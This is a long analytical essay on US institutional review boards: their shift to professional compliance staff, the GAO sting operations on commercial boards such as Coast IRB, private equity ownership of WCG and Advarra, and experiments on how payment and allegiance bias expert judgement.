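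The sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) describe organisations that carry out a policy faithfully after it has lost its connection with the goal. Scholars often describe compliance offices as a case of decoupling, in which an organisation announces one policy and does something else day to day, but that fits compliance offices less well because their staff do follow the rules. Dan Markingson's case at the University of Minnesota seems to fit Bromley and Powell's description, because the FDA's inspection found nothing wrong where the state's auditor later found serious ethical problems.

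Babb tests the explanation by comparing review boards with two other kinds of compliance office. Banks and other financial firms also face inspectors who want detailed records, and their offices also bought software and hired outside contractors. Equal opportunity offices did neither. Workers who suffer discrimination can sue, and courts look for recognisable signs of good faith more than for complete records. The comparison suggests that the type of outside check shapes what a compliance office does, though three fields are too few to settle the matter and they differ in other ways.

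### What happens in the meetings

The sociologist Laura Stark observed three boards for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012). Members could not easily find out whether a researcher was trustworthy, so they judged from the application, and some took spelling mistakes as a sign of carelessness in the laboratory. They also settled new cases by recalling their board's decisions on similar ones, which Stark calls "local precedents". These precedents make each board more consistent, but they differ between boards, so two conscientious boards can grow further apart each year. Members also thought about future readers of their minutes, which suggests that professors as well as staff had come to fear inspection.

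Robert Klitzman's *The Ethics Police?* (2015) draws on the same 46 interviews that showed how loosely some boards handled conflicts of interest. Klitzman thought that differences between boards often came more from members' personalities and an institution's past troubles with regulators than from community values. Boards that had been through a federal investigation tended to become stricter. Many interviewees said that each board reflected its community's values, but they could give few convincing examples. This evidence is members' own impressions, but it agrees with what Babb heard from administrators.

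Researchers have measured disagreement among boards by comparing how they judge the same proposal. Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent three deliberately flawed proposals to university boards in the early 1980s. The 22 boards that took part differed substantially in the ethical, methodological and consent standards they applied, and some approved studies with serious flaws.

A 2006 paper by the family physician Lee Green and colleagues tracked how local review boards handled a low-risk observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. Thirty-one boards required a full review, ten used a faster procedure, one exempted the study, and one rejected it as too dangerous. People can reasonably disagree about risk, but such a wide range of decisions suggests that the boards weren't applying the same rules consistently. The reviews took about 4,680 hours of staff time.

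Local review can also make a document worse. William Burman and colleagues (2003) compared the consent forms for two tuberculosis trials before and after local boards edited them. The boards made a median of about 46 changes per form, and about 85% of the changes did not affect the meaning. The edits made the forms harder to read and introduced errors into about two-thirds of them. One would expect this from reviewers who can correct wording but cannot observe whether patients understand it.

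These studies show that review boards were still inconsistent during the first years of hiring professional staff. They do not show that the staff caused the inconsistency, since Goldman and Katz found plenty of it when volunteers ran the boards. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by sending one proposal to the same boards before and after they hired staff.

### The cost to research

Schrag's history *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) argues that federal health officials extended medical rules to the social sciences with little evidence that interviews and surveys were hurting people, and without properly consulting social scientists. In *Outsourcing Ethics* he adds that the present system may discourage controversial work. Babb doubted whether a graduate student today could repeat her research of the 1990s, when she travelled to a semi-authoritarian country and quoted professionals by name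 on government policy. A signed form or a promise of anonymity would not always help such people, and could sometimes endanger them or defeat the purpose of the interview.

Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that review boards do more harm than good. A subject's death in a study causes a scandal, but no one notices, or blames the board, when a patient dies because a useful study started a year late. Boards therefore have a strong reason to delay studies and add conditions.

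The best-known example is a project in more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan, where doctors used a short checklist when inserting catheters and infections fell by up to two-thirds. The review board at Johns Hopkins, which helped run the project, had treated it as exempt from full review. In 2007 the federal office decided that this was wrong and that patients' consent should have been considered. The project stalled until the office relented in February 2008. Other boards would have learned that reading the rules generously could get them into trouble.

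Schneider is persuasive about the incentives, but the conclusion that the whole system does net harm requires an estimate of how many injuries boards prevent. Researchers may drop dangerous plans because they know a board will review them, and nobody has counted those plans. The lack of evidence on outcomes weakens the critics' case as much as the defenders'.

### The case for professional staff

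Defenders of the professional staff can point out that the volunteer boards they replaced often broke federal law, and that Wan and Gelsinger died while such boards were the norm. Few professors have time to master overlapping regulations from the health department and the FDA, or to make sure that colleagues follow them in hundreds of studies. A full-time specialist does, and will remember how the office treated a similar case last year. Professional staff may also be fairer than professors in one respect, because they are less likely to want to help a friend's study or hold back a rival's.

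PRIM&R emphasises that Babb does not use "bureaucracy" as an insult. She follows Max Weber, who thought salaried experts working from written rules could handle large tasks better than amateurs. She also believes the system has avoided catastrophes like those of the late 1990s, and that its local offices are "a great deal better than nothing" in a country with strong opposition to regulation.

Schrag disputes the record on safety. Some research subjects have died since then, and at one dirty, overcrowded testing centre, an executive's spouse owned the board that oversaw the trials. A lack of scandals is weak evidence of safety, because the Tuskegee study went on for 40 years before a reporter exposed it. Still, the critics have no better measure showing that subjects are less safe than they were under the volunteers, and it would be surprising if knowing the law made boards worse at protecting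 people.

Britain's experience is some evidence that an institution can have competent staff without pushing the committee aside. Dove studied the National Health Service's research ethics committees, which a national body coordinates, and found that staff were essential but members still clearly played the central role. Dove has also seen professional staff multiply in Canada and Australia, which leave review to local institutions, as the United States does. This suggests that the change is not peculiarly American, though it fits Babb's view that local offices grow when central government gives them little direction.

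### Whether this is co-optation

The federal government applied the first pressure, and it wanted more oversight, so this case looks quite different from Eli Lilly withdrawing a gift or Geron choosing its own ethics board. For several years the compliance offices were stricter than the rules required and held up research that brought in money. Fear of the regulator explains that period better than co-optation does, because a university that had simply captured its board would have made it lenient.

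The change of personnel did make the boards more dependent on their institutions. A tenured professor who volunteers for a board can annoy the dean and still keep their professorship, whereas a compliance manager reports to senior administrators and has no other post to go back to. Administrators told Babb that they felt obliged to help their institutions avoid bad headlines. That is a reasonable goal for an employer, but it is different from protecting research subjects. The two aims coincide when a dangerous trial might become a scandal, but they conflict when the institution would be embarrassed by a sociologist's awkward questions or by staff admitting that an earlier approval was a mistake.

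The later push for speed is closer to what critics of industry describe. *Outsourcing Ethics* quotes Babb as saying that an office may treat a company running a risky trial as "a valued client" while putting an unfunded anthropologist "through the third degree." If this is common, strictness depends partly on what a researcher is worth to the institution. But this is an observation from the field, and nobody has compared how boards treat equally risky studies that bring in different amounts of money.

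The professionalised board is partly co-opted under the broad definition used here, which doesn't depend on intention. Its staff protect the institution from federal penalties, and the institution pays them to do so. But the institution still cannot overrule the board's refusal to approve a study, however dependent the staff have become.

### Lighter rules and a smaller federal office

The main federal regulations are called the Common Rule because many agencies share them. The health department and 15 other agencies proposed a revision in September 2015 and published the final version on 19 January 2017. Most of it took effect in January 2019. The revision ended routine yearly reviews for many low-risk studies, widened the exemptions, excluded oral history and journalism from the definition of research, and required consent forms to begin with a short statement of the key information. Babb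 considers these changes modest. Schrag thinks a more ambitious reform failed because the existing system suited so many of the people who worked in it or paid for it.

Since January 2020 the revised rule has also required most federally funded studies conducted at more than one American institution to rely on a single board. This prevents the kind of confusion that the 43 clinics experienced, but no second board can notice what the first one missed, so a careless board's mistake applies at every site.

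Molly Klote directed the Office for Human Research Protections, which enforces the Common Rule for the health department, for six months in 2025. In *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025), she said that nobody had collected data on whether single-board review or the new consent requirement was working. Klote had found single-board review "incredibly difficult" in an earlier job at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Some universities' computer systems did not meet federal security rules, so the department could not send them its data and had to grant many exceptions. While directing the research office, Klote arranged for Veterans Affairs to fund a post to organise experiments on the rules, including randomised trials. The agreement was still unsigned when the government dismissed her in July 2025.

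In 2022 the FDA proposed single-board review for the trials it regulates, but it did not finish the rule. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to bring early drug trials back from China and Australia, revives the idea and says the FDA is "considering rulemaking". BioCentury notes that rulemaking can take more than a year. The plan says duplicate reviews add burdens without benefiting research subjects, and it estimates that board approval, contract negotiations and other requirements can add up to 13 months before a trial enrols anyone. That figure combines all these steps, so it doesn't show how much of the delay the boards cause.

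The health department is also considering another revision of the Common Rule. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* mentions wider exemptions for low-risk research and easier approval of trivial changes to a study. In a critical newsletter article, *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, Gill (2026) reported that officials also want to redefine "undue influence", the improper pressure that can make someone agree to take part. The department has not published the wording, so it is too early to say whether the new definition would weaken protection or only clarify the old one.

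The office that frightened universities around 2000 has since become much smaller. Its founders' advisers recommended at least 42 employees. It had 22 when Babb visited, and PureSource News reported in 2026 that it was down to ten. It also reported that the office had gone about a year without directors for its policy, compliance and education divisions. A department spokesperson said the office could still do its job. According to Public Citizen, the government disbanded the office's advisory committee in the spring of 2025. Klote had persuaded NIH to pay for routine inspections that did not depend on a complaint, but the plan stopped after the official who had agreed to it retired.

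When the office receives a credible complaint, it normally starts by asking the institution to investigate itself and send a report, a procedure HHS still describes on its website. This saves work for a small office but gives the local staff who write the report a great deal of influence.

Babb thought that local, privately run offices might survive hostility to regulation in Washington, and they are now doing so. Universities still employ their compliance staff, accreditors still want records, and the FDA and NIH can still impose penalties. If universities did the paperwork mainly because they feared federal inspectors, some of it should gradually disappear, but no one has measured whether it has.

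Serious investigations will suffer sooner. After a research subject's suicide at the New York State Psychiatric Institute in 2021, the federal office found failures throughout the institute, including in how its board reviewed proposals. Lisa Buchanan, who then led the compliance division, said in a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society that the case took up 60–70% of the division's time. The office suspended health department funding for the institute's clinical research until October 2024. Two months later the institute agreed to at least one inspection visit within a year, but according to PureSource News no visit has taken place.

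## Audits and undercover tests of commercial review boards

Federal inspectors learn about a review board mostly from its records, which seldom show how it would handle a dangerous proposal. In January 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, set out to test this by sending boards one. It tested only commercial boards, which charge a fee and had taken over much of the drug industry's review business from universities.

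### The fake device

Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, reported the results to a House subcommittee. GAO's investigators, who had no medical expertise, invented a device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a gel that surgeons would supposedly put in a woman's abdomen to help her heal after surgery. The gel matched several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices, which companies normally need the agency's permission to test on people. The investigators avoided this requirement by claiming the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale.

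They sent the proposal to three commercial boards, chosen because they required less initial paperwork than other boards. Two rejected it. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the proposal, and its manager later said she had worried about serious infections. A member of the other said it was the riskiest proposal he had seen there. The third board, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, asked for a consent form that a ten-year-old could read, then approved the study 7-0. Its minutes described the gel as "probably very safe".

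The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing transcript, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), gives more detail about that vote. According to the subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, the proposal called for a litre of the gel, and GAO had based it on a real product that the FDA withdrew after deaths and infections. A doctor on Coast's board had wondered whether the FDA clearance was genuine, but told colleagues that a lack of clearance would not change the recommendation. The board's chair voted yes without reading the whole proposal. Coast's members usually voted within 48 hours of receiving a study, and the company had sent researchers a coupon for a free review.

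None of the three boards noticed that the researcher's CV and licence were forged. The two that refused the proposal would still have protected patients, because they read it carefully and asked for evidence of safety.

### The fake review board

GAO also set up its own review board, which used a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!" The board's president was a three-legged dog named Trooper. The health department registered the board online without checking the information. The department then approved an "assurance" from the fake device company, which had named GAO's board as its reviewer. An assurance is a promise to follow federal rules, which a company must make to receive federal research money.

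Three federal employees were handling about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month. Department officials told GAO that the assurance process did not meaningfully protect against manipulation. But one of the boards that refused the gel said the company's assurance number had made it look credible.

Five real companies asked about the services of GAO's fake board, and a sixth sent it a proposal to add a clinic to an ongoing trial of invasive surgery. The board could have approved the new site without registering with any federal agency, because the trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product. A research coordinator later said the company had chosen the board for its low price and quick turnaround. GAO turned the work down. One customer can't represent the whole market, but a careful board would struggle to keep customers who choose an ethics reviewer on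 price and speed.

### Coast's reply and closure

Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told the subcommittee on 26 March 2009 that the company was the victim of fraud. Its press release, *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2009), pointed out that Coast had asked for proof of the researcher's licence and that GAO had sent a forgery. Dueber said that Coast had spent over $100,000 defending itself and laid off at least five people. Coast also said that no patient in a trial it reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm.

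Review boards normally rely on sponsors to tell the truth, but Coast discovered the fraud within hours of the subcommittee asking for its files, about four months after approving the study. The forged documents also don't explain why a doctor on the board thought FDA clearance made no difference. By 30 March, Dueber had dropped the complaint and promised twelve reforms, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Heeds Call of Congress and Pledges Comprehensive Reforms* (2009).

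The reforms came too late to save Coast. *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) lists five violations that the FDA identified, including a failure to determine that the study minimised risks to subjects. Coast agreed to review no new FDA-regulated studies and to allow no new subjects into existing ones, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009). Several important customers left, and Coast closed with about 300 studies under way. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reports that it planned to transfer them to other boards.

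Thomas Donaldson thought reputation would keep ethics consultants honest, and he could cite the customers who left Coast as evidence. But Coast's reputation suffered only after Congress publicly exposed it, and by its own count Coast had already overseen thousands of trials.

An earlier incident at Coast shows commercial pressure more directly than the gel test does. *FDA briefly suspends IRB's ability to do expedited reviews* describes how the board rejected a sponsor's advertisement as coercive. The chief executive at the time then appointed a new member and told him to review the advertisement alone through expedited review, a fast procedure meant for low-risk matters. The FDA objected that the new member lacked the necessary experience and that the advertisement did not qualify for the procedure. Officials can't overrule a board's refusal, so the chief executive seems to have tried to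 get around it by choosing a different reviewer.

### A second fake trial

In 2010 someone sent several boards another fake application, copying the plan of a completed drug trial and inventing a sponsor and an investigator. Essex, a for-profit board in New Jersey, approved it. FDA's warning letter to the board, *Essex Institutional Review Board, Inc 7/26/11* (2011), does not identify the sender. CenterWatch's *Essex scolded by FDA after phony clinical trial sponsor* reports that the investigator had the same name and address as the one in GAO's test two years earlier.

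The trial's drug belonged to a class with a well-known risk of serious heart problems. FDA inspectors found no sign in the minutes that Essex had considered this risk, and the consent form did not mention it. Essex had also not checked whether the investigator's Virginia medical licence was valid. Essex proposed that sponsors should vouch that their applications were complete. FDA rejected this as inadequate because the board has to analyse the risks itself.

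The inspectors also found a serious mistake in another study, unrelated to the fake sponsor. Essex had asked the sponsor to move a warning about graft rejection to a different paragraph of the consent form, then approved a version that omitted the warning. This error is arguably more troubling than approving the fake trial, because real patients could have signed that form.

*Nature* responded to the Essex letter with an editorial calling for careful supervision of for-profit boards, according to BioEdge's *Who is watching the IRB watchdogs, asks Nature*.

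### How much three boards can show

GAO's test showed that a registered, busy commercial board could unanimously approve a dangerous study, but not how often this happens. Even if GAO had drawn its three boards at random, one approval in three would be consistent with a true approval rate from about 1% to 91% (95% confidence interval). GAO instead chose boards with light paperwork, which probably made an approval more likely. Kutz told the subcommittee that he could not say whether the failures were isolated.

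The test also can't show that commercial boards are worse than university boards, because GAO did not send the proposal to any university boards. University boards have failed similar tests, including one that Goldman and Katz ran in the early 1980s. And two of the three boards GAO tested rejected the proposal, so a fee from the sponsor does not always produce a lenient review.

A proper comparison would need far more reviews. If commercial boards approved 20% of dangerous proposals and university boards approved 10%, researchers would need about 200 reviews from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The United States has far fewer than 200 commercial boards, so each would have to review several proposals without becoming suspicious.

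### Two companies and 44% of drug research

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that independent boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards (42%) for the first time. Two companies, WCG and Advarra, conducted about 92% of the independent boards' reviews in 2021, or about 44% of all reviews of such research (0.92 × 0.48 = 0.44).

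These figures come from forms that researchers submit voluntarily, and they leave out medical devices and some biological products. The pandemic may have exaggerated the last part of the rise, because it closed many university and hospital research programmes. Independent boards' share was 41% in 2020 and rose seven points in a single year. But it had already grown a great deal by then, so the pandemic can't account for most of the change.

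WCG and Advarra both grew by buying other boards with money from private equity firms, which try to make companies more valuable and then sell them. WCG began in 2012 as a merger of Western, the oldest independent board, and Copernicus. Copernicus had overseen a trial of the antibiotic Ketek and failed to tell the FDA about 83 notices of protocol violations. Advarra began in 2017 as a merger of two boards.

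Most of the 11 experts GAO interviewed worried that private investors' interest in profit or speed could make a board pay less attention to possible harm. Three thought for-profit boards might be more willing to approve a study to please a client. But GAO also heard that investors' money paid for well-trained staff, and that independent boards could meet several times a week while university boards waited for busy volunteers. Two independent boards said they took about three weeks from submission to approval, compared with about 18 weeks at two boards attached to institutions. Faster approval benefits patients waiting for a new treatment if the review is equally good.

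Five of the six independent boards that GAO studied barred people involved in business operations from serving as members. Some boards forbade members to own shares in the company or kept financial information from them. These rules reduce a member's personal stake in a vote, but members still know that sponsors pay for the company's services.

The independent boards in this small sample did less to monitor studies after approving them. Two of the six made routine visits to research sites, compared with four of the five boards attached to institutions. But those four did not make routine visits when they reviewed studies for somebody else. Distance may therefore explain the gap better than profit does, since a hospital's staff are close to its trials, while a central board may oversee clinics in 30 states.

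### How often inspectors visit

About 2,300 boards were reviewing federally regulated research in the United States in April 2021. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, or about one visit per board every 17 years. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. At four a year, it would visit about one board in 600.

Dividing by 2,300 boards understates how active both offices were, because neither oversees every board, although more than half answer to both. One organisation may also run several boards.

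| What one counts | FDA, at 133 inspections a year | OHRP, at three or four a year |
|---|---|---|
| All boards (about 2,300) | One visit every 17 years | One in 580 to 770 each year |
| Boards the office oversees (FDA 1,481; OHRP 2,149) | One visit every 11 years | One in 540 to 720 each year |
| Organisations running those boards (FDA 1,042; OHRP 1,641) | One visit every 8 years | One in 410 to 550 each year |

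The pandemic also lowered the FDA's annual average, since the agency did only 20 inspections in 2021. OHRP did fewer routine inspections than its target suggests, completing just one in each of 2018 and 2019 and none in 2020 or 2021. Its visits are more thorough than the FDA's, because an OHRP team examines 30 to 50 studies and watches a meeting, whereas FDA inspectors sample up to three studies.

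Counting boards is a poor way to decide where inspectors should go. Independent boards made up only 2% of all boards, but the FDA later found that they reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates. It also found that they made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection, which may have been a fair share for the number of boards but was very low for the number of patients involved.

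The inspections give slight evidence that independent boards follow the rules less well. The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 7% of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% of inspections overall. The rate was 10% for boards belonging to private research organisations and other businesses. But the most common failings in the FDA's formal letters were poor minutes and missing written procedures, so these percentages are weak evidence of whether patients were safe.

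Inspectors also choose boards partly by how many studies each one reports, and some of those counts are wrong. One organisation with eight boards entered their combined total for every board, which made each look about eight times as busy as it was.

GAO made four recommendations, and its December 2025 update shows uneven progress:

- OHRP should make the numbers in its registry more accurate. GAO considers this partly done. OHRP had rewritten the registration form but was waiting for its leaders to review it.
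- OHRP should assess each year whether it inspects enough boards. This remains open, and the office says that staff cuts will slow its work.
- The FDA should make the same assessment. This is partly done, and GAO expects to close it after reviewing the FDA's written procedures. The agency plans to inspect high-volume independent boards at least once every five years. Visiting every board that often would take more than 300 inspections a year, about three times what it now manages.
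- Both offices should bring experts together to find ways to measure how well boards protect people, and adopt them where appropriate. GAO closed this as implemented because the meetings took place, although the health department adopted no new measure.

### Novo Nordisk, WCG and Advarra

Inspecting a board's minutes may not reveal who owns the company that runs it. In *How Private Equity Oversees the Ethics of Drug Research*, Bogdanich, Kessler and Singer-Vine (2025) investigated the owners of WCG and Advarra for *The New York Times*. In late 2019 the parent company of Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes drug Ozempic, bought a stake in WCG. Two of the parent's officials joined WCG's corporate board.

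WCG reviewed 17 Novo drug trials between 2012 and late 2019, and at least 46 in the six years after the investment. The yearly rate rose from a little over two to nearly eight. This suspicious-looking rise could have other causes, since Novo was testing Ozempic's main ingredient against obesity, liver disease and kidney disease in those years, and WCG was taking over rival boards. Bogdanich and colleagues do not report how many American trials Novo ran in either period. If Novo ran about three times as many a year after 2019, WCG's share would hardly have changed.

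Sarah Babb, who wrote the history of compliance offices, told the reporters that the arrangement sounded like "a grave conflict of interest." It is a conflict even if WCG was never lenient, because one of WCG's owners profits from Novo's drugs. The reviews are confidential, so outsiders cannot check for leniency. Novo said it expected its partners to meet strict ethical standards. WCG would not discuss clients, but in a 2021 filing for investors it denied having a conflict and said it kept its commercial interests separate from its ethics reviews.

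The same filing warned that regulators might disagree, because WCG also sells other services to the companies whose trials it reviews. It now earns more from helping to run trials, for example by designing them and finding volunteers, than from reviewing them. WCG could therefore lose much more than the review fee if a refusal annoyed a client.

Advarra's position is similar. In 2022, the private equity firm Blackstone and another fund bought a majority stake in Advarra. Blackstone also owns a company that pays for trials of experimental drugs. The reporters found that Advarra had reviewed trials of at least ten drugs in which that company had invested. Advarra said that Blackstone had never tried to influence a review, and Blackstone said it did not make operational decisions for the drug companies.

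Four former Advarra employees described pressure to process consent forms faster, and three of them said there were quotas. Alana Levy, who had edited the forms, said that people who fell short were warned and that those who exceeded a certain number could earn a bonus. Advarra denied setting quotas or paying bonuses for volume or speed, and said it had recommended changes to the great majority of the trial plans it reviewed. The former employees' accounts concern the work of editors rather than the votes of board members, but the Essex case shows that a warning can be lost when a form is edited.

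John Ennever, a former vice president of Western, said its new owner laid off 30% of the workforce in 2012 and replaced outside board members with employees. He believed the cost-cutting made reviews less rigorous. Ennever may have held a grudge against the company, and the owner declined to comment. If he is right about the replacements, they made reviewers more dependent on the company.

In the article's most disturbing case, Advarra approved a trial in which 274 volunteers had genes that made brain injury from the drug more likely. The trial's plan prevented them from learning their test results. Two of them died, and more than 100 others had bleeding or swelling in the brain. Advarra answered that ethics panels in other countries had approved the same plan. Those approvals don't excuse Advarra's decision, but they make profit a less convincing explanation for it, unless the foreign panels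 were under similar commercial pressure.

### Should anyone profit from ethics review?

In 2006, *PLoS Medicine* published *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?*, a debate between Ezekiel Emanuel, Trudo Lemmens and Carl Elliott. Emanuel, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health, defended for-profit boards. He argued that university boards have conflicts of interest too, because their institutions want the money and prestige that research brings, and that nobody had shown for-profit boards to be worse. Lemmens, a law professor in Toronto, and Elliott replied that a for-profit board depends on the companies it is supposed to restrain, and that these companies can switch to another board if it is too strict.

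Emanuel is right that universities are not neutral, as the University of Minnesota's long defence of its psychiatric trial shows. But as Lemmens and Elliott pointed out, a drug company could hire another board for its next trial, while a professor whose university board refused a study traditionally had to change it or abandon it. This difference is shrinking as universities send more of their reviews to outside boards.

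In *Institutional Review Board Quality, Private Equity, and Promoting Ethical Human Subjects Research*, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2020, Holly Fernandez Lynch and Stephen Rosenfeld suggested independent boards that operate as non-profits as a compromise. They considered the private equity model especially likely to undercut a board's ethical purpose. A private equity firm had hired Rosenfeld to run Western after buying it in 2007, asked him to do marketing, and after two years told him to leave.

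A non-profit board could keep the full-time staff and frequent meetings that make commercial boards fast. It would have no investors hoping to sell it at a profit, and no drug company's parent could buy a stake in it. But it would still need fees, and sponsors could choose a more agreeable competitor. To remove that pressure, someone other than the sponsor would have to choose the board.

Nobody can say whether patients would be safer under such a board, because no validated measure shows which kind of board protects people better. GAO cites four reviews of the research that found no such measure. Nine of the 11 boards GAO studied collected performance data, but mostly on turnaround, the number of reviews, customer satisfaction and the like. Injuries are a poor measure of a board because they are rare and also depend on the sponsor, the researchers and the drug.

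GAO suggested mock proposals as one way to make progress. Boards of every kind could agree to receive a few invented studies each year without knowing which ones they were, and independent experts could count how many of the planted dangers each board noticed. This would measure how well boards spot risks rather than how safe actual patients are, but it would include the university boards that GAO left out in 2008.

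## Experiments on how payment changes expert judgement

Nobody appears to have randomly assigned bioethicists to different payers and compared their advice, but researchers have run experiments of this kind on other paid experts, including pollution auditors and forensic psychologists. Because the researchers decided who worked for whom, clients picking sympathetic experts can't explain the results. It is less clear how far the results apply to people who give moral advice.

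### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The factories in this experiment normally chose and paid their own auditors, much as drug companies choose commercial review boards. The auditor measured pollution in three seasons each year and reported to the state regulator, which could close a factory or cut off its electricity.

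The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid about $480 on average for an audit that would cost around $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues took this low price as a sign that auditors often skipped some of the measurements (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

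The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories for two years. They randomly placed 233 factories in the new system and left 240 in the old one. In the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy, with the more accurate half of the auditors receiving about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter receiving $700.

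Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory complied. These false readings were about 80% less common under the new system. Some cheating probably continued, because 39% of the new system's particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings at the same factories.

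Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pollutant as within the limit when working under the new system. This suggests that the firms' honesty depended on the terms of the job, and that the new system did not simply attract more honest firms. Comparing the same firms' readings with the engineers' gives weaker evidence, because the difference between the two systems was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

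Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. More honest reports therefore changed what factories did when someone with legal power was likely to act on them, and a company's ethics adviser usually doesn't report to anyone with such power.

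The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who pays, because the researchers also changed who chose the auditor, how much the auditor earned and how likely a false report was to be caught. They had too few factories to test each change separately. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the bonus started for everyone in the new system at the same time, so this comparison was not randomised.

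Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts work best together. If a central fund paid the auditors but factories still chose them, factories could shop for a lenient one. If nobody checked the readings, auditors could take the higher fee and carry on as before.

The Gujarat paper cites similar evidence from credit ratings, where researchers compared an agency that charges the companies it rates with one that charges investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the first agency probably had more business at stake. That comparison was not an experiment, but it comes from a very different market. The Gujarat experiment covered two regions of one state for two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

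### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that court records can't show whether expert witnesses change their opinions to suit the side that hires them, because lawyers look for experts who are likely to support their case. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues avoided this problem in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists.

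Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes an experiment in which researchers offered experts free training in two tests of how dangerous a sex offender is, on condition that they came back about three weeks later to score case files for $100 each. A retired lawyer talked to them for 15 minutes, telling some that he worked for the prosecution and others that he worked for the defence. Both groups then scored the same offenders. Only four of the experts guessed that the job was not real.

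One of the tests, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, requires the expert to judge traits such as lack of remorse. Prosecution-side experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on it than defence-side experts did. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect for a short talk. The other test, the Static-99R, relies more on facts such as age and past convictions, and the gap was smaller. According to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013), a post on an advocacy group's blog, that gap was statistically significant for only one of four offenders.

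The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher on the psychopathy test. Measurement error alone should produce such a gap less than 3% of the time. This comparison probably overstates the effect of taking sides, and the three-point average gap is the better measure, because experts on the same side also disagreed a great deal with each other. If a three-point gap equals 0.85 standard deviations, two experts with no allegiance would differ by more than six points in a given direction about 12% of the time.

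Both sides paid the same, and no group worked unpaid or for a neutral court. The experiment therefore shows the overall effect of having a client, but can't separate the effect of the fee from that of loyalty to a team or whatever the lawyer said in those 15 minutes. It also can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high or the defence's too low.

When later asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, participants tended to name people unlike themselves. Those in public jobs named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones. Bioethicists who say that a fee has never affected them may likewise be sincere but poor judges of whether it has.

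Experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who practised where the death penalty was in force. Nine per cent would take capital cases for the defence but not for the prosecution, while none would do so for the prosecution but not for the defence. The 9% opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 68% who would work for any party. In a real trial, this self-selection and the lawyers' choice of experts would both add to any bias that the client causes.

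### Attempts to repeat the forensic result

Later experiments have had mixed results. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, McAuliff and Arter (2016) found that experts in child sexual abuse cases favoured the side that approached them, but mainly when the evidence was poor.

*Allegiance bias in statement reliability evaluations* (Sauerland and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments, with 143, 139 and 123 participants, in which students acted as expert witnesses in an abuse case. Each student received a letter from the defence or the prosecution that stressed the evidence for its side. In all three, students with a defence letter judged the child's account less reliable than students with a prosecution letter did. Telling students to consider both sides did not remove the difference.

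In *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims’ statements* (2023), Arbiyah and colleagues used the same case file and similar letters but found no sign of allegiance among 205 students. They ran the experiment online, and nearly half the people who started dropped out. Those who finished may not have cared much about an imaginary client. The students were also in Belgium and the Netherlands, where courts rely less on a contest between two sides.

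The most recent of these experiments used better-qualified participants. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany who could answer questions about assessing witnesses. They randomly told each participant that the defence, the victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. Ratings of the witness's credibility did not differ significantly between the three groups. But when participants listed the evidence that had mattered most, those working for the defence chose more items that counted against the witness than those working for the victim's lawyer did. The difference was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047).

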